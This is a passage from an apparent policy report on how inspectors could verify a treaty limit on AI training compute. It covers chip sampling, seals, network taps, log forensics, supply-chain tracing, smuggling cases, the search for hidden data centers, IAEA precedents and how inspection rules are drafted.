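Catching a forbidden training run from the chips' own logs would take far more work. Shavit's separate formula for this assumes that each chip saves a trace about every ten days. Applied to the mandate's limit, it requires inspectors to read about 630 chips a month at this one site to have a 90 percent chance of catching, within 30 days of its end, a run that reached at least twice the limit. The number is high because fewer than 400 of the site's 100,000 chips would be enough to do 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so most samples would miss them. At six chips per person-day,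 inspecting the site would take more than 1,200 person-days a year. No inspectorate could do that at many sites, which is the main argument for monitoring instruments that remain on site between inspections.

### Seals and cameras

A chip count starts to go out of date as soon as inspectors leave. Seals show whether anyone has opened a cabinet since the last visit, and cameras record who went near it. Baker and colleagues note that data centers already have security cameras as standard. A treaty would need tamper-evident cameras, which inspectors would check on site.

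Seals are hard to use in data centers because every replacement of a failed part could break one for a legitimate reason. The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem at plants that make nuclear fuel, where material moves all the time. The operator files running reports of its operations in a "mailbox", and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the reports with what they find. A data center could log repairs and chip movements in the same way, though the example mandate asks for much less frequent updates.

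Safeguards technicians do this work professionally. They install, test and read the equipment, and replace it when it fails. They also have to accept inspection of their own devices, because the host will want to take apart a random sample to make sure that a camera, for example, has no hidden functions.

### Network taps and power sensors

A network tap is a device that copies data passing along a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the boundary between a data center and the outside world. It works as follows:

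1. Everything entering or leaving the data center passes through the device.
2. The device rewrites the parts of each message, such as its exact timing, that could carry a hidden signal.
3. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, because even a tiny change in the data produces a different one.
4. The hashes go to the inspectors over an optical fiber that splits in two, so the operator sees exactly what the inspectors receive and knows that no secrets are leaving with it.
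5. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator must supply the original data to a secure facility, where computers check that it matches and that it fits the declared work.

Random selection saves labor here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks give a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Computers do the checking, so this takes much less labor than inspecting 3,200 chips.

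The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building unseen, but it would not detect the computation itself. It also works only if every connection runs through it. On a visit, a data-center network engineer would trace the cables to look for any that bypass the device, and confirm that the hardware still matches the agreed design.

Taps between chips would reveal much more about what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues consider these very hard to build, because the links carry terabytes per second through proprietary hardware that someone would have to redesign. Taps between servers are more practical, but traffic of 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only a sample.

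Power sensors are simpler. A meter on each server or rack shows how many hours the chips were active, and inspectors can compare this with the hours the declared jobs should have taken. Estimating the amount of computation from electricity use is harder, because AI chips run at anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well the engineers have tuned it. Weather also affects speed, and Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the training speed of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

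At this site, 1 percent is the output of a thousand chips. A single run at the mandate's limit would use only about 0.03 percent of what 100,000 H100s can compute in a year. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch thousands of chips working for several months, and they say that external sensors suit situations where a small undeclared fraction is tolerable. The mandate requires much finer detection. Sensors could support the other evidence at a large site, but inspectors could not enforce the limit with sensors alone.

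### Preserving the logs

The operator's records of what each cluster ran are the best evidence of what the chips did, if nobody has altered them. Protecting them is a job for a digital forensics examiner, who does the same for police and courts. The examiner notes where each record came from and who has handled it, copies it, and hashes the original and the copy to prove they are identical. If a government later disputes a finding, the case may depend on this paperwork.

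AI inspectors could rarely take away a complete record of a training run, because it includes the model itself, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Under the schemes proposed by Shavit and by Cankaya and colleagues, inspectors would take hashes instead, and the operator would have to keep the underlying data in case they asked for it. Inspectors could then hold the operator to account for failing to produce the data, or for producing data with a different hash, without reading any of it.

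The examiner would therefore spend less time searching hard drives than a police examiner does, and more time checking that the hashes were complete and their timestamps made sense. The treaty's access rules would determine how much else inspectors may look at.

### Testing whether the logs match the declared work

Authentic, unaltered logs can still be false, because the operator may have recorded something that never happened. To test for this, analysts would repeat part of the work. A training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. Analysts would choose two consecutive checkpoints at random, resume training from the earlier one using the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the later one. For a model already in use, they would rerun a random sample of requests and compare the answers with the original ones.

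Large jobs on AI chips involve some randomness, so an honest rerun may not match the original exactly. Analysts need to know how much honest reruns vary before they can call a difference suspicious. Baker and colleagues think that operators could eliminate most of the randomness with little overhead when a model is answering requests. For training, they cite experiments in which the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

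A fabricated record that reruns correctly is a harder problem. Researchers have proposed that a treaty require a model's starting point and the order of its training data to be verifiably random, which makes it difficult to work backwards from a desired result. They have also proposed testing whether each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data, as real models tend to. Baker and colleagues call these defenses powerful, but add that experimental tests have been limited and that someone may find a way around the defenses. Analysts would also have to judge whether the declared jobs needed all the chip-hours the operator attributed to them, because an operator could exaggerate one job's chip-hours to hide another job.

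The reruns need computers that both sides trust. One proposal is a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that the inspectors supply and guard while the host controls everything that leaves the room. The output could be as little as a pass or a fail.

This step suits evaluation staff better than any other. They write scripts that run models thousands of times, they know what a normal training run looks like, and they often judge whether a difference between two results is meaningful. UK AISI also has some practice with the confidentiality problem. According to Baker and colleagues, it ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, that tested AI safety using confidential computing. This is a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data.

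### Examining suspect hardware in a laboratory

Chips that look wrong should go to a laboratory, along with a few that look fine. Technicians can strip a chip one layer at a time, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, and compare the circuits with the design that the manufacturer disclosed. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and fight patent cases, so the specialists exist. The work is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometers wide. A laboratory could speed it up by stripping many copies of the chip to different depths at the same time, but this would destroy more chips.

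Sources differ on how much a laboratory could prove, mostly because they consider different culprits. Shavit considers an owner who alters a finished chip, and expects most hardware attacks to leave physical damage that would be almost impossible to hide from a later inspection. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of checks for flaws planted during design or manufacture, which found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A laboratory would probably be good at catching the owner and much less reliable against a manufacturer working with its government. The manufacturer is a serious concern for an American team examining Chinese chips, or a Chinese team examining American ones.

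*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable", though labor-intensive. But it also cites a four-level scheme for AI audits. The scheme's designers consider its highest level, which includes destructive tests on sample hardware, "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues arrange methods like these into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance without the others. A state that wanted to cheat would have to get past all of them, and one layer might reveal efforts to defeat another. Secretly altering a chip design, for example, would involve people who might reveal it.

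| Layer | How it works | Maturity | Who still has to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip records what it ran and signs the record | Some versions are on sale, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them | Chip designers and hardware-security researchers |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data moving between chips or servers, and analysts compare it with the declared jobs | Designs exist; analyzing the data reliably is an unsolved problem | Network, optical and chip engineers; machine-learning researchers |
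| Power and other analog sensors | Meters estimate total use, and analysts rerun some of the declared jobs | Basic meters are ordinary products; the analysis is unproven | Instrument makers, power engineers, machine-learning researchers |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Usable soon; effectiveness uncertain | Lawyers and investigators, with little new technology |
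| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable soon; effectiveness uncertain | Trained interviewers and interpreters |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies, intercepts and cyber operations | In use for other treaties; hard for third countries to check | Existing agencies, with AI specialists added |

The chip layer would reveal the most, because only the chip has direct access to its own code and data. Its flaws are also the hardest to fix. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type, and engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because they are separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone and attach to existing machines. Baker and colleagues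 still expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Large AI projects involve many people, which makes the other three layers plausible. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably omit the people who built and maintained the data centers. Under one proposal, a treaty would require companies to send employees regularly to a building that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. A government could respond by confining a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

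An inspectorate that opened next year would therefore have to rely mostly on people who can count, interview and investigate. The engineers who could make the technical layers work would be in laboratories rather than on inspection teams. This is a problem for a treaty that limits computation, because informants are more likely to know that a secret project exists than how many FLOP it used.

### Building the equipment

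In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them immediately but verifiable after five years of serious effort. This rating is more encouraging than it sounds, because they deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid improvement in algorithms, AI training spread over many small sites, and military users with secrets to protect. It is also consistent with the verdict that inspection can be deployed now, since inspectors could count chips today even though they could not yet establish what the chips had computed.

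Harack and colleagues describe one scheme with two main components. The first is simple monitoring hardware for data centers, used only for verification. The second is a data center that both sides have checked, where computers could test confidential records without revealing them. Neither exists at the scale a treaty would need.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts. The team would need a network engineer, a fiber optics specialist, a cryptographer, and an engineer who can program specialized chips to process millions of messages per second. These specialties are not unusual, but none of them appeared in the institutes' job notices.

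Building equipment that a government would rely on for its security is a much larger project than building a demonstration. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programs first, then having the best available security experts attack the equipment, and only then mass-producing it. Precise monitoring could require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every AI chip. Using one per server rack would be far cheaper but would leave larger errors.

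Money has been scarce. Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, about a twentieth of what UK AISI spends in a year, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. But operating costs may not be the obstacle. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less, assuming someone has already developed a secure and affordable way to check the chips.

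The institutes could help with this before any treaty exists. Baker and colleagues suggest that the institutes fund research and join pilot programs, and that NIST run a contest to break the proposed designs. UK AISI's red team would be well suited to attacking the software, but it would need to work with hardware specialists to attack the rest.

### Which steps evaluation staff could take on

No institute has tested its staff on this kind of work, so the following assignments are judgments based on the institutes' known teams and job postings.

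| Task | Evaluation staff | Specialists to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the building, power and cooling with the declaration | Would need years of experience | Data-center electrical and mechanical engineers |
| Choose the random sample and analyze the results | Could do it now | None, beyond a statistician to check the method |
| Open servers and read serial numbers | Could learn | Server technicians |
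| Decide whether a chip is genuine | Would need years of experience | Chip-test engineers |
| Maintain seals and cameras | Could learn | Safeguards technicians |
| Check network taps and power sensors | Cyber staff could learn to interpret the data | Network, optical and power-metering engineers |
| Copy and preserve logs | Cyber staff could learn | Digital forensics examiners |
| Write analysis scripts, study workloads and rerun declared jobs | Could do it now | Security researchers who specialize in fabricated records |
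| Take chips apart in a laboratory | Would need years of experience | Failure-analysis engineers |

When an evaluator's test gives a strange result, the usual cause is a bug, and the developer will often help find it. An inspector has to consider that someone may have arranged the result on purpose. Baker and colleagues think experience in computer security research will be especially useful for developing verification methods, because that field assumes an intelligent opponent. Staff at the institutes whose job is to break safeguards already think this way. Colleagues who mainly write and grade tests may find this change in thinking harder than learning the mathematics of sampling.

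The tasks that staff could learn are mostly procedures. A careful person can learn to check a seal or match a serial number fairly quickly, and a penetration tester already knows much of what a forensics examiner does with a copied drive. But an institute would gain little by retraining scarce machine-learning researchers as server technicians, because data centers already employ many people who are better at that work. The researchers would be more useful on the reruns, which require experience with large training jobs that few people outside the AI companies have.

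## Tracing chips and finding undeclared sites

Inspectors can open servers and rerun jobs only at sites that a state has declared, and a government that meant to break the treaty would probably keep its chips somewhere else. An inspectorate could discover this by tracking chips from the factory and noticing when some disappear, or by searching for the building that houses them. Most of this is desk work, and the people who are good at it have usually spent their careers working with customs forms, bank records or satellite images.

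### From the factory to the data center

An AI chip passes through several companies, often in several countries, before it is used for training. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, such as billing and warranty claims. A treaty would have to require the companies to share these records with whoever maintains the chip register.

| Stage | What happens | Useful records | How chips can drop out of sight |
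|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Machines print many chips on each silicon wafer | Wafer numbers and test results | Someone records working chips as faulty |
| Packaging | A contractor cuts the wafer up, joins each good chip to its memory and tests it | Counts in and out, serial numbers | Chips become scrap on paper only |
| Server assembly | A manufacturer mounts the chips on baseboards, usually eight to a board, and builds the boards into servers | Lists matching chips to boards and boards to servers | Boards leave separately as "spares" |
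| Sale and resale | Distributors and resellers pass the servers on | Orders, invoices, payments, export declarations, statements naming the final user | False customers, shell companies, new labels |
| Installation | The operator puts the servers in racks | Site inventory, repair and warranty records | Servers leave after an inspection, or dummies take their place |

Factory output is hard to audit because many chips come out faulty. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 wafers with 60 chips on each and reports that 30 percent of the chips failed. If the true figure was 28 percent, someone could divert 1,200 working chips and the totals would still add up. An auditor would compare the failure rate with those of similar batches and ask to see the scrap.

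Once chips have serial numbers, auditors can follow each one until its first sale. Resale is probably the weakest stage. An honest first buyer may resell to someone in another country, and the manufacturer may hear nothing more until somebody asks for a repair. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a chip register that owners would update at every sale. They think governments could set one up in less than a year. The register would depend on sellers telling the truth, so it would also need staff to check the entries.

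### Why tracking starts at the factory

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart think that tracking chips from manufacture is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Scher is also the first author of the draft treaty behind the example mandate. Their main reason is that a data center can be small and still be worrying. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity when they wrote. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites. Twenty hidden sites with 5,000 chips each could then replace one conspicuous site with 100,000, and a determined government could easily afford this even if splitting up the chips added 30 percent to the cost.

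The example mandate makes the search even harder, because a thousand H100s could break its training limit within two weeks and, at the same power per chip, would need only 1.2 megawatts. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If that trend has continued, the computing that took 6 megawatts in late 2024 would now take a little over 2 megawatts.

Searching for buildings would also waste a lot of effort. In 2024 more than 80 percent of the electricity used by data centers went to work other than AI. That share has presumably fallen since, but inspectors who visited every large data center would still find many with no AI chips. Some would house a government's classified networks, and the host would strongly resist letting inspectors in.

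When Scher and Thiergart wrote, fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips, few enough for inspectors to watch continuously. Those factories depended on specialized equipment from very few suppliers.

The weak point is the chips that already exist. Millions left the factory before anyone tracked them centrally, and Scher and Thiergart concede that finding them would require a less reliable mix of self-reporting, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that new chips would take more than a year to become a large share of the world's computing capacity. Even then, the old chips would matter under a limit as low as the mandate's, because a thousand H100s made in 2023 can exceed it.

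Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years to develop. They also recommend searching for undeclared sites, and they think this may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

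### Two smuggling cases

Enforcing American export controls already requires investigators to trace AI chips. In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that sent Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, a Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The H200 is similar to the H100 but has more memory.

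One of Hsu's orders was for 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 chips, at a price of $55.6 million, according to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. At that price, about $23,000 per chip, $160 million would buy nearly 7,000 chips. A cluster of that size could reach the mandate's limit in less than two days. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips, so the buyers probably received fewer than 7,000.

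The paperwork hid what the goods were and where they were going. In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that another man's employees removed Nvidia labels in American warehouses, replaced them with labels for an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. A customs specialist might catch this from the price alone, since each board in Hsu's order cost about $185,000. If the exporter had also lied about the price, the specialist could still compare the weight, packaging and supplier with those of ordinary computer parts.

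Accountants traced payments, which no inspection of the goods could reveal. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same sum as the deposit on the order. Although the invoice showed an American company buying from a well-known supplier, the payments pointed to someone behind the buyer. In all, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. The Wire China found regulatory filings in which one of Fortune Global's suppliers described it as a subsidiary of a company called Shengda.

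Criminal investigators had to connect the payments, the boxes and the people. Prosecutors allege that one defendant recruited people to inspect mislabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, told them not to mention China, and helped devise a story to get detained equipment released. Proving such allegations takes interviews, seized messages and search warrants. An international inspectorate could conduct interviews but would have no power to search or arrest.

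A larger case bears directly on the chip counts that inspectors would do at declared sites. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to Gizmodo's report on the indictment, the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If an eight-chip server cost $300,000, those shipments to China would have contained more than 13,000 chips.

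The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to fool Super Micro's compliance staff, and used them again when the Commerce Department planned an inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two people using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers from genuine boxes and move them to the fakes, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. One defendant, a broker, has pleaded guilty, while the co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

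If the allegations are true, an inspector who checked only the stickers would have approved the warehouse. Inspectors would need to switch on a sample of servers and read the chips' numbers electronically. Tracers would need to ask why a company with a few billion dollars' worth of servers was using so little electricity.

### The staff behind export enforcement

The Gatekeeper investigation involved Commerce Department export agents and Homeland Security investigators in Dallas, FBI offices in New York and Washington, and four named prosecutors. The network they investigated moved perhaps 7,000 chips, and investigators could get warrants. An inspectorate tracing a similar batch would need much of the same expertise and would usually have to ask a government to do anything that required legal force.

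The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licenses and investigates violations. It is unclear how many investigators it has now, but its budget gives a rough idea of its size. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that the White House withheld $20 million of the bureau's emergency funding in spring 2025. Senators put that at 10.5 percent of the bureau's total funding, which implies about $190 million a year, or 19 times what Congress gives CAISI. The money also has to pay for licensing and for controls on many goods besides chips.

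The workload has grown since then. In October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a California company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Justice Department, 2026, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*). A November rule requires licenses for AI chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, writes that the Commerce Department is stressing enforcement and spending less time helping companies comply. But some former officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling (CBS News, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*).

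Both accounts may be true, because a department can announce tougher enforcement and still lack the people or the will to follow up its leads. An inspectorate would face the same problem if it hired analysts to find suspicious shipments but nobody to investigate those shipments. It would also recruit from the same pool of experienced chip investigators, which is unlikely to be large because the United States only began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022.

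Export control differs from treaty verification in that the government sets the rules alone and can change them overnight. On the day prosecutors announced Gatekeeper, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, as The Wire China (2026) noted. Treaty investigators would need to care about every unexplained chip, whether or not its sale was legal.

### Looking for the building

If chips have already gone missing, analysts can look for signs of where they are running. They can use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence for monitoring other states' compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to customs data, financial records and whistleblowers, since a government can use these without the suspected state's permission. The paper also suggests how a state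 could defeat each method.

| Evidence | Possible sign of a hidden site | Possible innocent explanation | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling units, waste heat, deliveries of equipment | An ordinary data center or a factory | Build underground and pump the heat into a lake |
| Electricity use | A large, steady load with no declared purpose | Cryptocurrency mining or heavy industry | Build inside a power plant |
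| Trade data | Chip imports far above what declared sites need | Stockpiling or resale abroad | Make chips at home or use old ones |
| Finance | Large payments to chip suppliers | A cloud company expanding | Pay through shell companies |
| Insiders | A report of an unknown building or project | A grudge or a misunderstanding | Keep the project small and secret |

Each row needs a different specialist. An imagery analyst learns what a normal cooling plant looks like from above and compares pictures over months. A power engineer knows that a data center's electricity demand doesn't change between shifts the way a factory's does. Trade analysts already do similar work for arms exports. Under the State Department's Blue Lantern program, officials check buyers before granting a license, before shipment and after delivery.

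Financial investigators rely on banks to notice odd transactions. Wasil and colleagues cite a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. Banks can spot suspicious chip purchases only if someone tells them what to look for, so the investigators would have to work with hardware specialists.

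Insiders may reveal more than any other source, but somebody has to protect and reward them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information produces. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. A treaty body would probably collect no fines, so member states would have to pay for any rewards. Its informants might also need to move to another country.

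Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about satellites than Scher and Thiergart, because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. The disagreement is mostly about the size of sites. Wasil and colleagues say these methods could plausibly detect large sites, but they list computing spread over many small ones as an important limitation. An inspectorate enforcing the mandate would worry mainly about small sites, so imagery analysts would be more useful for checking leads than for producing them.

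### Weighing rival explanations

Many buildings resemble a secret data center, so when violations are rare, most of the buildings that analysts flag can be false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 buildings of the right size, two of which hide undeclared chips. Analysts combine satellite images and electricity data into a test that flags 90 percent of the hidden sites and 5 percent of the rest. The test will flag about 52 buildings, about 50 of them wrongly, so each flagged building has only a 3 or 4 percent chance of being a violation. The mandate allows at most 20 requested inspections a year, so visiting every flagged building would take more than two years.

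Now suppose that trade analysts can link the owners of 80 percent of hidden sites, and 2 percent of innocent ones, to unexplained chip purchases. Both tests would flag only two or three buildings, each with about a 60 percent chance of hiding chips. These percentages are invented, but they show why an inspectorate would gain more from a second kind of evidence than from slightly sharper satellite images.

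The calculation works only if the two tests are independent. If analysts read the electricity data as suspicious because of a tip about the owner, they have counted the tip twice. Two informants may also have heard the same rumor. Good analysts trace each report to its origin before adding it to the case.

They also list the innocent explanations and the evidence that would distinguish them from an AI data center. A cryptocurrency mine and an AI data center both turn a lot of electricity into heat around the clock, so a better thermal image would not distinguish them. Import records might, because bitcoin miners use different chips. A cold-storage warehouse would draw more power in summer than in winter. If the evidence fits two explanations equally well, they should say so in their report, and the inspectorate decides whether to use one of its 20 visits to find out.

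### How the IAEA learned to look for undeclared activity

The IAEA once concentrated almost entirely on declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons program in Iraq, a country the agency had been inspecting for years. Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, the complex where inspectors had been checking declared material.

The agency first responded in the early 1990s by using its existing authority to make short-notice visits and take environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material on a surface. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, described the change as a "radical departure" from past practice because the agency now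 tried to assess all of a country's nuclear activities.

This created new kinds of jobs. Analysts in two new offices searched open sources such as scientific papers, trade publications, company information and news, and compared commercial satellite images with what states had declared. In 2004 the agency added a Nuclear Trade Analysis Unit to study the covert networks that sell nuclear equipment, and to keep what it learned on file after staff left. An AI inspectorate would want a similar unit from the start, since the same brokers and shell companies may turn up in several smuggling cases.

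The agency judges each country yearly, and analysts explain the basis for that judgment in a confidential state evaluation report. The agency completed and reviewed 76 of these reports in 2004. It took five years to reach its first overall conclusion about Japan, which had a large nuclear industry and submitted a great deal of information. A first conclusion about the AI industry of the United States or China might take as long, while a forbidden training run could finish in a weekend.

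Inspectors still did most of their work at known sites. In 2004 the agency carried out 2,302 inspections, compared with 124 visits under its wider access rights. Analysts had not replaced the people who count nuclear material, because an analyst needs a reliable account of the declared material to notice that it doesn't fit the other evidence.

In an early case, North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation two years before. Inspectors took samples at the plant. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples indicated several operations in different years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared.

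The laboratory could not show where the rest was. American satellite pictures suggested that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste at two sites, and the agency asked to visit them. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in 2003. Although the inspectorate had done its job well, the other governments could not make North Korea comply.

In 2004 the agency's analysts noticed that current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority had published papers describing nuclear experiments that Egypt had not reported. Egypt acknowledged that it should have reported some of the work, which was on a laboratory scale. The analysts could find it without spies or satellites because they knew enough nuclear chemistry to see that a published experiment was missing from a declaration.

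State Department and IAEA officials told GAO that the stronger measures had revealed undisclosed activities in Egypt, South Korea and Iran. That account is somewhat generous in Iran's case, since an exiled opposition group had publicly exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Safeguards experts warned that a determined country could still hide a weapons program, and the IAEA had no system for measuring how good it was at finding one.

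Open-source analysis would transfer to AI better than sampling would. Analysts could read technical papers, job advertisements and planning applications much as their nuclear colleagues read chemistry. But AI has no good equivalent of the North Korean samples, because chips, unlike plutonium, leave no residue in a building once someone removes them. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend more heavily on its accounts, and the closest equivalent to a telltale sample would be a factory record of 10,000 chips that don't appear in any register.

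### What an international body can do for itself

Without any intelligence service, a treaty body could still compare declarations with inspection results, buy commercial satellite images, study published trade statistics, read material in every major language, and run a confidential channel for informants. If the treaty required chipmakers and server assemblers to report their sales, the body could also trace most new chips to their first buyer. None of this requires secret sources, so the body could show its reasoning to all its members.

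The inspectorate would have to rely on governments for intercepted communications, agents inside a foreign project, cyber operations and the best satellite images. It would also need them for many customs and bank records, which national laws usually keep confidential. These sources are the most likely to reveal a small site that a state has hidden carefully. Scher and Thiergart list spies, analysis of the power grid and cyber operations as ways to find undisclosed data centers, but an international organization could hardly carry out spying or cyber operations itself.

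Governments choose what intelligence to share, and sometimes it is wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents the United States had passed on about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Its staff could tell because they had the expertise to check names and dates themselves. An AI inspectorate would need the same ability. If the United States gave it a picture of a Chinese warehouse, it would want an imagery analyst who could judge what else the building might be and a trade analyst who could look for chip shipments going there.

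The safest way for the inspectorate to use national intelligence is as a lead on where to look, which it then tries to confirm with evidence it can show to others. This will fail in some cases, either because the host has emptied the building or because the government that supplied the intelligence won't let the inspectorate reveal enough to justify a visit. The draft treaty's separate American and Chinese verification efforts would partly make up for this, since each could act on secrets it would never share, but smaller members would then have to decide whom to believe.

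### How far UK AISI's intelligence links help

UK AISI's links to the intelligence agencies would help the two sides communicate. Someone who has worked in an agency knows what to ask for, how to read a carefully worded report and how much confidence to place in it. Evaluation staff could also tell intelligence officers which details matter. For example, a hall drawing little more than a megawatt may be big enough to exceed the mandate's limit.

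The links would help much less in locating hardware. Understanding how criminals might use a chatbot to attack a bank does not particularly help an officer trace servers through Southeast Asia. In Britain, other bodies do that work. HM Revenue & Customs enforces export controls, the National Crime Agency receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and the armed forces employ imagery analysts. An inspectorate that wanted British help in finding undeclared sites should probably go to these bodies first and ask UK AISI to interpret what they find.

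CAISSI is much smaller but may be better placed. It and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so its staff and the export investigators answer to the same secretary. This gives them an opportunity to work together but doesn't ensure that they will, and the opportunity would shrink if CAISSI's senior officials moved to the White House.

A skilled evaluator might be the first to notice if a state released a model that seemed to need ten times as much computation as its declared training runs. Customs officers and imagery analysts cannot provide this kind of evidence. Better algorithms would be an innocent explanation for the gap. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, or ninefold in two years, so the developer might only be about two years ahead of what the evaluators knew. The developer might also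 have trained its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Evaluators could look for signs of that and estimate how likely each explanation was, but even if they suspected hidden training, they would not know which building to visit.

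## Writing the rules inspectors work under

Even when analysts know which building to visit, inspectors can enter it only if a treaty gives them the right. The rules must specify in advance who may enter, what they may open or copy, and what counts as a violation. Otherwise, an engineer who finds 400 unregistered chips has no agreed way to turn the discovery into a finding that the host government must answer. Treaty lawyers draft the rights and duties, and procedure writers, ideally people who have done inspections, translate them into instructions and forms.

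### From treaty article to inspection report

The rules come in layers, with more detail at each step down.

| Text | What it settles | Nuclear example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty article | The forbidden act, and who may ask for an inspection | The test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions and lets any member request an inspection | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Inspection protocol | Inspectors' powers, deadlines and permitted methods | Inspectors start work within 72 hours of reaching the country | The right to open servers and rerun declared jobs |
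| Facility agreement | How the general rules work at one site | The IAEA and a government agree where in a plant to measure material | Where the cameras go, and who removes the servers |
| Operational manual | Procedures and forms | How far apart to place seismometers | How to draw a random sample of chips |
| Inspection report | What the inspectors found | Preliminary findings in a standard format | Serial numbers that don't match the register |

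Changing a treaty article usually means asking every member to ratify the change, while a council can often amend an annex or a manual by itself. Drafters therefore try to put provisions that technology will soon make outdated in annexes and manuals. A computation limit is hard to place because it is central to the bargain but may need revising every year or two. The best place for the number is probably an annex that the council can amend.

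Drafters can also leave too much for the inspectorate to decide. *Article IX*, a draft article on enforcing bans on AI research, assigns a division of the inspectorate to "develop and implement verification mechanisms", and suggests interviews and embedded auditors. Leaving the methods open makes the article easier to sign, but inspectors would have no agreed methods until the division had finished developing them.

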